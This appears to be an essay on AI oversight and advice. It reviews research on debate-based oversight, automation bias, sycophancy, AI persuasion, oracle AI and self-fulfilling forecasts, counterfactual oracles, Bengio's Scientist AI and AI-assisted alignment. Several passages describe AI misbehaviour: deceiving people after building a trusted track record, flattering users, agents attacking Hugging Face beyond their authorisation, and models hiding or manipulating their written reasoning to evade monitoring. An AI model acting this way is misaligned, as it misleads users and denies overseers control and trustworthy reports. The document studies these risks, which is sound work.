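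In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how well oversight works when the AI is more capable than its overseer. They rated models on the Elo scale used in chess and estimated how often oversight would succeed when the overseen model was 400 points stronger, a gap at which the stronger chess player would be expected to take about ten points out of eleven. Debate was the best of the four methods they tried in game-like settings, succeeding about 52% of the time, while one that involved finding hidden flaws in code succeeded only 10% of the time. The rate fell further as the overseen systems grew stronger. Oversight that fails about half the time is of little use when failure means releasing a dangerous system, though it is useful if failure only means running the test again.

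Debate also has a theoretical weakness. A dishonest debater can build an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knows it contains a mistake but can't find it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a remedy. One system breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how probable each one is, without having to locate the exact mistake. They prove that an honest debater can then win with about as much effort as its opponent, provided the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. It is not known whether real research questions meet that condition.

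Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, doubt that debate can yet deal with evidence whose parts depend on one another. Suppose that ten experiments each suggest that an AI is honest. Together they make a strong case if they are independent, but they may be worth little more than one experiment if all ten assume that the AI can't tell when it is being tested. Each experiment could be sound on its own, so an opponent would have no specific error to point to. The judge, whom the debate was meant to help, would still have to decide how much the ten results overlap, which is a large and fuzzy question.

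## How do people treat advice from AI?

Most people who ask an AI for advice read the answer and decide how far to follow it, without a rival AI to point out mistakes or a proof checker to run. Psychologists studied this decision long before chatbots existed, when the adviser was usually a statistical formula, and their two best-known findings seem to conflict.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts. All participants then chose whether to tie their pay to the algorithm's future forecasts or to a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human, because people lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

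Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran six experiments and found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. They did this when making estimates about a picture and when forecasting which songs would be popular and who would be attracted to whom. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

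The two results are compatible. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail, while Logg's mostly knew only that the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm. People may expect a lot from a machine until they see it make a mistake.

### Measuring how far people follow advice

For numerical questions, the usual measure is the weight of advice. It is the fraction of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person covers when revising:

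weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If somebody guesses that a jar holds 200 sweets, an AI estimates 300, and the person settles on 260, they have moved 60% of the way to the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.6. It would be 0 for someone who ignored the AI and 1 for someone who adopted its figure. The measure doesn't depend on whether the advice was accurate. If the jar holds 210 sweets, the weight is still 0.6, although the advice increased the person's error from 10 sweets to 50.

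*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated such weights for 69 people making forecasts. They put a weight of about 0.65 on advice from a company's AI, and 0.55 on advice from either a personal AI or a human expert. With so few people, the estimates are rough (the 95% range for the company's AI is 0.42 to 0.79), so they don't show that people preferred either AI to the expert. The formula above gives lower weights for the personal AI and the expert, 0.41 and 0.44. By either method, people moved roughly halfway towards the advice.

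When answers are either right or wrong, researchers can study cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates how often people then accept the AI's advice when it is right from how often they accept it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

Suppose a person disagrees with an AI on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them. The person switches to the AI's answer on 56 of those 70 and on 21 of the other 30. The advice has helped a lot, raising their right answers from 30 to 65 (the 56 they accepted and the 9 they were right to keep). But they switched 80% of the time when the AI was right and 70% of the time when it was wrong, so they could hardly tell good advice from bad. They would have got 70 right by always switching.

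In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI that couldn't argue for their answers, so the results may be a poor guide to how people treat a chatbot.

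### Mistakes that people could have caught

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people an adapted version of a test on which the obvious answer to each question is wrong. In a typical question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult an AI assistant and did so on more than half of the questions. Hidden instructions made the assistant answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

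Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no assistant. The gap between those two conditions was large (Cohen's *h* of 0.81, where 0.8 counts as large). Consulting the AI also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. According to Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, participants accepted the AI's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

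Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from sensible delegation, such as using a calculator. Wrong advice lowered people's accuracy even when they were paid for right answers. Surrender was more common among people who trusted AI more, enjoyed thinking less, or scored lower on a test of reasoning.

Anyone can check the price of the ball in a few seconds by adding five cents to $1.05. These people could have caught the mistake, but many of them didn't try. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice also became less willing to admit that they didn't know the answer, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money by being accurate.

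Professional training only partly protects people from bad AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans using suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI. The most experienced readers classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Logg's forecasters made the opposite mistake by ignoring an algorithm that would have improved their work. Expertise seems to make people rely less on an AI without making them reliable judges of when to follow it.

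### When nobody tells people the right answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad AI adviser. Participants answered thirty two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an AI that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four discussions, the AI defended the right answer each time for some participants and the wrong answer each time for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

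In one of the experiments, about two hundred students held full conversations with the AI. The fifth question was especially hard for the AI because every participant had already answered it correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the AI had to talk them out of that answer. The table shows the share who abandoned it.

| | AI right on the first four questions | AI wrong on the first four questions |
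|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn the right answers | 38% | 48% |

Students who got feedback learned to distrust the bad adviser, although a fifth of them still followed its advice. Students without feedback showed no sign of learning, since the difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, on questions they were unsure about, students followed an adviser with a perfect record over 90% of the time and one that had always been wrong 89% of the time. Afterwards they said that the bad adviser had made more mistakes, so they had noticed some difference, but it hadn't changed what they did.

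The 67% figure should worry anyone who plans to rely on an AI's track record. These students had good evidence that their adviser was reliable, and that evidence led them to give up a right answer more often than students who had no feedback. An AI could prepare to mislead people on one important question by correctly answering the ones they check.

Jones and colleagues also compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers recruited online. The AI got people to agree with its answer 83% of the time, while the human advisers did so 65% of the time. On the last question, the AI succeeded 90% of the time if it had a perfect record and 55% if it had been right only half the time. A perfect record gave the human advisers almost no advantage.

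People were also bad at working out why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, which gave feedback, students rated two explanations for the consistently wrong AI almost equally, giving 5.7 out of 7 to errors and 5.9 to instructions to mislead them. The AI had in fact been instructed to mislead them, and could have answered correctly if asked. People might therefore mistake a scheming AI for one that is merely unreliable, and would then hope for a more capable version.

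Most of these participants were psychology students, and few commercial chatbots are instructed to defend a wrong answer no matter what. But the participants could judge the advice more easily than people usually can. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask AI about things they don't already know. The results of financial or dietary advice take years to appear. A failed job application has many possible causes, and some historical and political questions never get a decisive answer.

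Researchers can only score laboratory tasks that have known answers. The questions people most hope AI will settle don't have them, so no experiment can directly count how often people wrongly accept an AI's plan for the economy or its verdict on its own safety. The closest substitute is the results from the students who got no feedback.

### The appeal of an adviser who agrees

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how sycophantic AI models are and how their flattery affects people. They gave eleven AI models a range of personal questions, and the models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models took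 the poster's side 51% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. Those who read the supportive reply rated themselves more in the right than the others did (by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other) and less willing to apologise or make amends (by 28% and 21%). In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an AI. Those who used the flattering version were 25% surer that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made no difference to these effects.

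The third experiment is weaker evidence about flattery than it first appears, because it compared an adviser that always approved with one that always disapproved, and did not test a fair one. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the disapproving model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The two experiments with imagined quarrels make a better comparison, because their critical replies at least matched what a crowd of people thought. All three experiments measured what participants said they would do, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

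For people who hope to consult AI on hard questions, the effect on trust matters more. In the preprint, participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the model again. They also described the flattering and critical models as objective or fair about equally often. People who choose a model by how good its answers seem will therefore tend to choose a flattering one.

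Flattery can also stop people from finding out that they are wrong about facts. Suppose someone sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and guesses that the hidden rule is "each number is two more than the last", when the rule is really "any even numbers". If a chatbot offers only examples that fit the guess, such as 10, 12, 14, the examples are accurate, but the person grows surer of the guess and never sees a case that would refute it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested 557 people on a task of this kind. Participants who used an ordinary chatbot were about as unlikely to find the rule as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guess. Participants who saw examples chosen without regard to their guess found the rule about five times as often.

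### Persuasion

AI used for persuasion can now change people's minds more effectively than skilled human persuaders can, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had prepared for about eight hours. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

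In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged about 294 words and were almost instant, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the number of factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with how much of what the partner said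 was false.

When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. So one conversation with an AI is unlikely to change somebody's politics for good. But people who use an AI as an adviser talk to it often, and even a temporary effect could sway a single decision, such as whether to release a model or sign a contract. The same persuasive skill would also help a misaligned AI influence the people who inspect it.

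### Moral advice

Moral advice can't be checked against a later event, as a prediction can, so people have little to go on except how good it seems. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillon and colleagues, 2025), Americans rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

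This shows that people like an AI's moral advice, but not that the advice is good. Cheng's participants gave higher ratings to replies that took their side in a quarrel, even though most people thought the participants were wrong. Dillon's participants were reading about other people's problems, so they had less reason to want a comforting answer, but they may still have rated a reply higher because it was fluent and considerate.

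An earlier experiment suggests that moral advice from AI can influence people even when the advice is inconsistent. *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes argued against it. The researchers showed one of these arguments to each of 767 Americans before asking them about such a case. The advice influenced people's judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much. Each participant saw only one answer, so none of them could have noticed that ChatGPT also gave the opposite advice. Later models may well be more consistent.

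### Getting people to trust AI the right amount

An obvious remedy is for the AI to say how sure it is, but this helps only if the AI is usually right when it says it is sure. Even then, a confident AI may make people surer of themselves without making them better at the task. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement rose and fell with the confidence the AI expressed. The effect lasted after people stopped working with the AI, and immediate feedback reduced it but did not remove it.

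General warnings do little. Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, but most participants in the first two experiments followed its advice anyway. Specific warnings look more promising. According to *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found that cues telling people when to doubt or trust an AI's forecast helped them adjust it in unusual cases. But someone has to know which cases are unusual. A bank can flag a loan application unlike any it has seen before, but every question about how to live with superintelligence is new.

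Track records work better, as Jones's feedback experiments showed, but somebody has to keep them. A hospital could record every diagnosis an AI suggests, compare it with what later tests reveal, and show doctors the results for each disease. Doctors might learn, for example, that the AI is good at spotting pneumonia but poor at spotting a rarer disease, which is more useful than knowing that it is right 90% of the time. This wouldn't work for advice on research strategy or ethics, because no later test shows whether the advice was right.

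People can also ask for a second opinion. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, participants who heard from both a company's AI and a personal one used both, and gave their own first estimate about a third of the weight. They gave it about the same weight when they heard from the company's AI alone. If the two AIs share their mistakes, the second opinion makes people more confident without making their estimates much more accurate.

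*Beyond AI advice* argues for combining human and AI answers instead of having the AI advise the person. Each answers without seeing the other's answer, and a fixed rule combines the two. The AI then can't talk the person out of a right answer, and the person's judgement remains separate evidence. This suits a diagnosis or a forecast, where there are a few possible answers or a number to average. It is much less useful for a question like how people should live once machines do most of the work, because the answers can't be averaged.

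## Would an AI that only answers questions be safe to consult?

Better habits only partly protect people from bad AI advice, so some researchers have tried to design a safer adviser. One old proposal is the oracle AI, which only answers questions. It can't send emails, move money or run a laboratory, and people can ignore its advice if it looks bad.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, examined the idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI that is free to act, but could still be dangerous.

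Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares oracles with "genies", which carry out a command and then wait for the next one, and "sovereigns", which have an open-ended mandate to pursue long-range aims in the world. *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Katja Grace's reader's guide to the chapter on these designs, explains that each can more or less do the work of the others. For example, someone could ask an oracle for the steps a genie would have taken, or even for a genie's program code. An oracle's added safety therefore comes from a person reading the answer before anything happens and being able to decide not to act on it, rather than from the oracle being weaker.

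### The case for an oracle

Armstrong argues that a safe oracle, an AI that only answers questions, is easier to build than a safe AI that acts on its own. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) he imagines libertarians, communists and religious groups each building an AI that they consider safe. Each group would have to give an AI that acts on its own a different set of values, but they would all want an oracle to stay confined and answer accurately. A full description of anyone's values would be extremely long, so Armstrong expects the oracle to be many orders of magnitude easier to make safe.

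This argument works best for questions of fact. An oracle doesn't need to share a user's politics to predict next year's wheat harvest, but it does to advise them on how a government should spend its budget. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI* calls a system that works out what people ought to do an "advisor", and considers a safe one as hard to build as an AI with a full understanding of human values. Many of the answers people hope to get from AI are advice of this kind.

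Bostrom adds that people could use even an oracle they distrust, as long as they ask for things that are easy to check, such as formal proofs. *Oracle*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, says that people might safely build a machine that reports which theorems have proofs, but that "we can't see how to use that capability to save the world". Saving the world is a high standard for a useful machine, but a fair one if people are counting on an oracle to rescue them.

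### What could go wrong with the answers

If training has left an oracle with an aim of its own, it could pursue that aim by choosing answers for their effect on the reader. Armstrong points out that it could offer an end to poverty and disease, along with whatever each reader most wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, played a confined AI in five text conversations with different opponents. He talked three of them into releasing him, although each would have earned $10 by refusing. Five informal games are weak evidence about machines, but AI systems have since beaten champion debaters at changing people's minds.

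Armstrong suggests checking a random sample of the oracle's answers. If people check 1,000 and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all the answers are wrong. This is good protection against carelessness. But if an oracle lies only once in 100,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including the lie, and that lie might be about whether the next AI is safe. Armstrong also suggests putting the same question to several oracles that can't communicate. Different oracles would probably tell different lies, so if they agreed, that would be some evidence that the answer was true, unless they had all learned the same mistake.

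An honest oracle can also do harm if people word their question badly. Suppose a hospital asks how to reduce the number of deaths on its wards, and the oracle recommends sending dying patients home. This would reduce deaths on the wards, but the hospital wanted to save lives. The staff would notice that mistake at once, but they might miss a similar one in a ten-thousand-step plan for a whole health service.

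Even a well-worded question can get an answer with side effects that the asker cannot see. An engineer who receives a design for a cheap battery can test whether it stores power, but may not think to test whether its waste builds up in rivers over fifty years. Asking the oracle to describe the consequences helps only partly because, as Grace points out, any description short enough for a conversation leaves out nearly everything about the future. The oracle would have to identify which details would upset the asker in order to mention them, and if it could do that, it could have avoided many of them in the plan.

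An oracle that is usually right creates a danger of its own, because people come to depend on it. Armstrong warns that an oracle could become so important to the economy that "we dare not turn it off, whatever it does". This could happen without the oracle deceiving anyone. If hospitals relied on an oracle for twenty years and stopped training doctors to make diagnoses, they would have to keep using it even after discovering a serious fault.

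Even a perfectly honest oracle could be dangerous in the wrong hands. A company or government that had the only one could ask it how to defeat every rival, and it would answer. Bostrom therefore doubts that oracles are clearly the safest design. Unlike an oracle, which serves whoever asks the questions, a sovereign could in principle serve everyone and resist anyone who tried to take it over. Clay Farris Naff, a science writer who commented on Grace's guide, wanted an AI that could refuse a genocidal command. That would protect people from a bad owner, but only by giving the AI some of the independence that the oracle design was supposed to remove.

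### An accurate forecast that causes a disaster

An oracle can cause harm without any hidden aim if its developers reward it for accuracy and people act on what it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this year. If the oracle forecasts 5%, customers stay calm and the risk stays at 5%. If it forecasts 99%, they rush to withdraw their money, which raises the risk to 99% and makes that forecast accurate too.

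A common way to score forecasts is by squared error. The bank's failure counts as 1 and its survival as 0, and the score is the square of the difference between that number and the forecast, so lower is better. If the forecast is *p* and the real risk is *q*, the expected squared error is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for misjudging the risk, and *q*(1 − *q*) measures how uncertain the event is. A weather forecaster can't change the chance of rain, so they get the best expected score by reporting it truthfully. Statisticians call a scoring method with this property a proper scoring rule. But the oracle's forecast changes the chance that the bank fails, so the oracle can also improve its score by making the event less uncertain.

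| Forecast | Risk once people have read it | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 |

The alarming forecast has about a fifth of the expected error, so an oracle that minimises its error will issue that forecast and start the run. It can do this without any ill will towards the bank, because a nearly certain disaster is easier to predict than an uncertain year.

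Squared error can reward a false forecast. Suppose a shakier bank has a risk of 50%, plus 0.4 percentage points for each percentage point in the forecast. Only a forecast of about 83% would match the resulting risk, and its expected squared error is 0.139. A forecast of 100% raises the risk to 90%, so it is wrong, but its expected squared error is lower, at 0.10.

Forecasts that affect what they predict are known as performative. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls such a forecast honest if it is still true after people react to it, and develops scoring rules for yes-or-no questions that favour forecasts very close to honest ones. Such rules would discourage the false forecast for the shakier bank. But the 5% and 99% forecasts for the first bank are both honest in this sense, so requiring honesty doesn't determine which one the oracle should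 give.

The problem gets worse when the oracle can choose its own words, because it can look for a phrasing that makes its prediction come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future dangers usually want a warning that proves false because they acted on it.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed removing the incentive to influence readers by never rewarding an answer that anyone reads. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

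1. A person asks for something that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle gives its answer, and a random draw then decides whether people will see it.
3. Occasionally the draw hides the answer for good. The automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to its accuracy.
4. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down without a reward, and only then do people read the answer.

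Since the oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, it gains nothing by influencing them. Its best answer is the expected value of the quantity in question, given that the answer stays hidden. For the bank, this is 5%. That figure remains true even if people publish it.

Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as an oracle to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 without a forecast, the oracle predicted 6, and publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. A published forecast would have had to be 10.5 to be correct. The oracle's error fell to zero when its forecasts were hidden, but not when they were published. An investor would have got the wrong number,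 but the oracle had no incentive to choose it for its effect on the market.

The counterfactual oracle also can't give useful answers to questions that nobody will test. If doctors ask whether a new treatment works and the draw hides the answer, they still have to run the trial, or the oracle gets no feedback. If the draw hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred. People also mustn't ask a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden. The first oracle could predict that they will, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

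The design is therefore of little use for the largest questions people want to ask. No automatic system can measure whether a plan for sharing wealth was right, and a country can't test the plan in secret. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a partial solution for an oracle that picks from a list of safe answers. If the question is which research project to fund, people can fund both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did, which they may judge by their own impressions. But because people see the answer, it could still be self-fulfilling, and a reward based on their impressions could favour a project that merely looked good.

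Others have proposed variations. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* has the AI plan as if its answers will be hidden, so that people don't have to discard real ones. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) makes forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where one can gain only what another loses. A forecaster would then gain no advantage by causing a bank run that made the future easier for all of them to predict.

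### Can a question-answerer stay one?

These schemes assume that developers can build a powerful system that only answers questions. Yudkowsky doubted this in *Dreams of Friendliness*. A hard question has many more wrong answers than right ones, so an AI has to search for a right one, and it needs goals to decide what to learn and think about next. A capable enough search might find that more computing power would help. In LessWrong's extreme example, an oracle turns all the matter around it into computers to answer one question better, and kills everyone in the process.

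Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that advanced AI need not carry out the actions it recommends. His example was Google Maps, which calculates a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. A "tool AI" would do the same for harder problems, calculating which action best served a purpose and showing the user that action, its likely effects and some alternatives. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the action.

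Bostrom replied that this safety might be an illusion. Solving a hard problem could take such a powerful search that the system would have to plan how to run it, and the plan might begin with getting more computers or removing people who could interrupt. He thought it might be better to build an agent deliberately, so that its designers could at least inspect its goals. Karnofsky's proposal is safest where designers can limit the search, as Google Maps does by searching only among roads. That is hard to do for a system meant to answer any question.

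Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a more practical objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that even if safe tools are possible, agents will outcompete them. Customers will pay more for a system that does a job than for one that tells them how to do it, and having a person approve every step slows the work down. Agents may also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations are worth the time.

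His commercial prediction has held up well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes the leading companies as increasingly focused on agents that can plan and act across almost any task a person can do. This doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's fear that a tool must turn into an agent. Companies chose to build agents because agents are useful, so a government or charity that cared more about safety could choose differently.

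### Bengio's Scientist AI

In a 2025 paper, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. His nonprofit, LawZero, published a detailed argument for the Scientist AI's safety in July 2026.

In an overview for general readers, LawZero names affordances (what a system is able to do) and goal-directedness as two of the pillars of agency. Older oracle proposals mostly took away affordances by confining an AI that might already have dangerous goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor that is unlikely to develop goals.

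Part of their method concerns the training data. Suppose a thousand web pages claim that a pill cures colds. A language model that learns by imitation becomes more likely to repeat the claim. The Scientist AI's data would record only that the pages made the claim, and the predictor would have to estimate whether the pill works. If sellers would have made the claim whether or not the pill worked, the pages are hardly evidence. The same method should let the predictor learn that people want power or fear death without adopting those drives, because it treats their statements as facts to explain.

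The other part is that training never scores the predictor on what happens after it gives an answer. The predictor learns only to explain a fixed set of data. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance. Training of this kind would not reward a predictor for causing a bank run.

Separate program code decides whether to release each answer. It uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm would be if people received the answer and if they didn't, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor. In the bank example, the odds of failure are 1 to 19 if the oracle gives no forecast and 99 to 1 if it forecasts a 99% chance of failure. The forecast multiplies the odds by about 1,900, so a sensible limit would block it. But the code relies on the same predictor to estimate the harm, so a dishonest predictor could get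 its own answers approved.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating that harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose a harmful scheme needed thirty particular wrong answers, and each had a one in ten chance of arising by accident. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of all thirty would be one in 10³⁰. Since training doesn't reward any answer for its consequences, it shouldn't push the mistakes into a harmful pattern. Their main theorem states that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain assumptions hold, including that such predictors are rare to begin with.

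The argument depends heavily on that assumption. Mistakes in a real neural network are often related, and a single false belief could produce all thirty wrong answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. The design is also incomplete, because Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve but don't supply an algorithm for it.

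The theorem covers only hidden goals that arise inside the predictor, not deliberate misuse or isolated unintentional errors. It also measures danger by what the training data can reveal, so the predictor could approve a poisonous new chemical, without any hidden goal, if nothing in the data suggested that it was poisonous. A lack of goals also wouldn't stop people from depending on the predictor too much, or stop its owner from asking it how to gain power.

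### How it compares with the agents on sale

The agents that companies sell in 2026 are almost the opposite of Bengio's predictor.

| | Scientist AI predictor | Commercial agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What training rewards | Explaining a fixed set of data | Imitating text, pleasing people and completing tasks |
| What the user gets | Probabilities and explanations | Finished work, such as a working program |
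| Who chooses the actions | People or separate code | Mostly the agent, within the permissions it has |
| Main evidence of safety | A mathematical argument with untested assumptions | Tests, monitoring and experience, including serious failures |

Training that rewards completed tasks can also reward methods the developer never intended. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they went far beyond what their developers had authorised. But agents have also done work that a predictor alone could not, such as writing and running the code for whole research projects. LawZero expects its predictor to help scientists by suggesting hypotheses, but someone else would have to carry out the experiments.

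LawZero is also researching extensions that would let its system act, although the theorem doesn't show that the resulting agents would be safe. LawZero also wants to use the predictor to supervise other companies' agents. An agent would propose an action, the predictor would estimate the chance of harm, and separate code would block the action if the estimate was too high. This could preserve much of what makes agents useful, but the predictor would have to model the agent's plans well enough to identify dangerous ones.

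Switching off a commercial agent's tools doesn't give users the same protection. The agent can then only answer questions, like an oracle, but its developer still trained it on people's approval and on completed tasks. Any habit of flattery or deception it picked up in training would remain in its answers.

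## Can AI be asked to work out how to align AI?

A company could ask an AI how to align AI. The leading companies are drawn to this idea partly because their own researchers say they don't know how to do it.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Singh quotes him in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* as adding that the company was not clearly on track to solve it.

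OpenAI's chief scientist made a similar admission the same month in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. He explains that a model can behave well in the situations it met in training and badly in new ones. One alignment method, rewarding a model for following written principles, works well on average, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face respected a rule against manipulating people while breaking other rules. Another method is to train a model on text that encourages good conduct, but if the model later has to achieve very hard objectives, it may learn to bend its good-sounding reasoning until it permits whatever works.

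Imperfect training would matter less if people could see when it had failed. OpenAI mainly checks for this by reading the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable, because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down and are better at manipulating what they do write. He would like a proper theory of how training carries over to new situations, but doubts that OpenAI can develop one soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI".

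Some researchers are less worried. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, and David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports both changes of mind but argues that some of the biggest problems remain. Hubinger and Pachocki work on these problems at AI companies, and neither has an obvious reason to understate his employer's progress.

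### The plan to have each AI align the next

The companies don't expect people to align a superintelligence directly. The plan is roughly this:

1. People align an AI that is about as good at alignment research as the best human experts, and test it until they trust it with the work.
2. They run many copies of it to look for better ways of training and testing AI, and check what the copies find.
3. They use those methods to build a slightly more capable AI, and test that one too.
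4. The new AI takes over the research and helps to align its own successor. People hand over more of the work in each round.

I. J. Good hoped for a machine docile enough to tell people how to control it. This plan involves a series of small steps instead of one large one, and people have to take only the earliest steps mostly on their own.

Jan Leike's March 2022 essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* proposed building an AI just capable and aligned enough to speed up alignment research. The title borrows a business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. OpenAI made this approach its official programme in July 2023, when Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever set up a Superalignment team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured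 by then.

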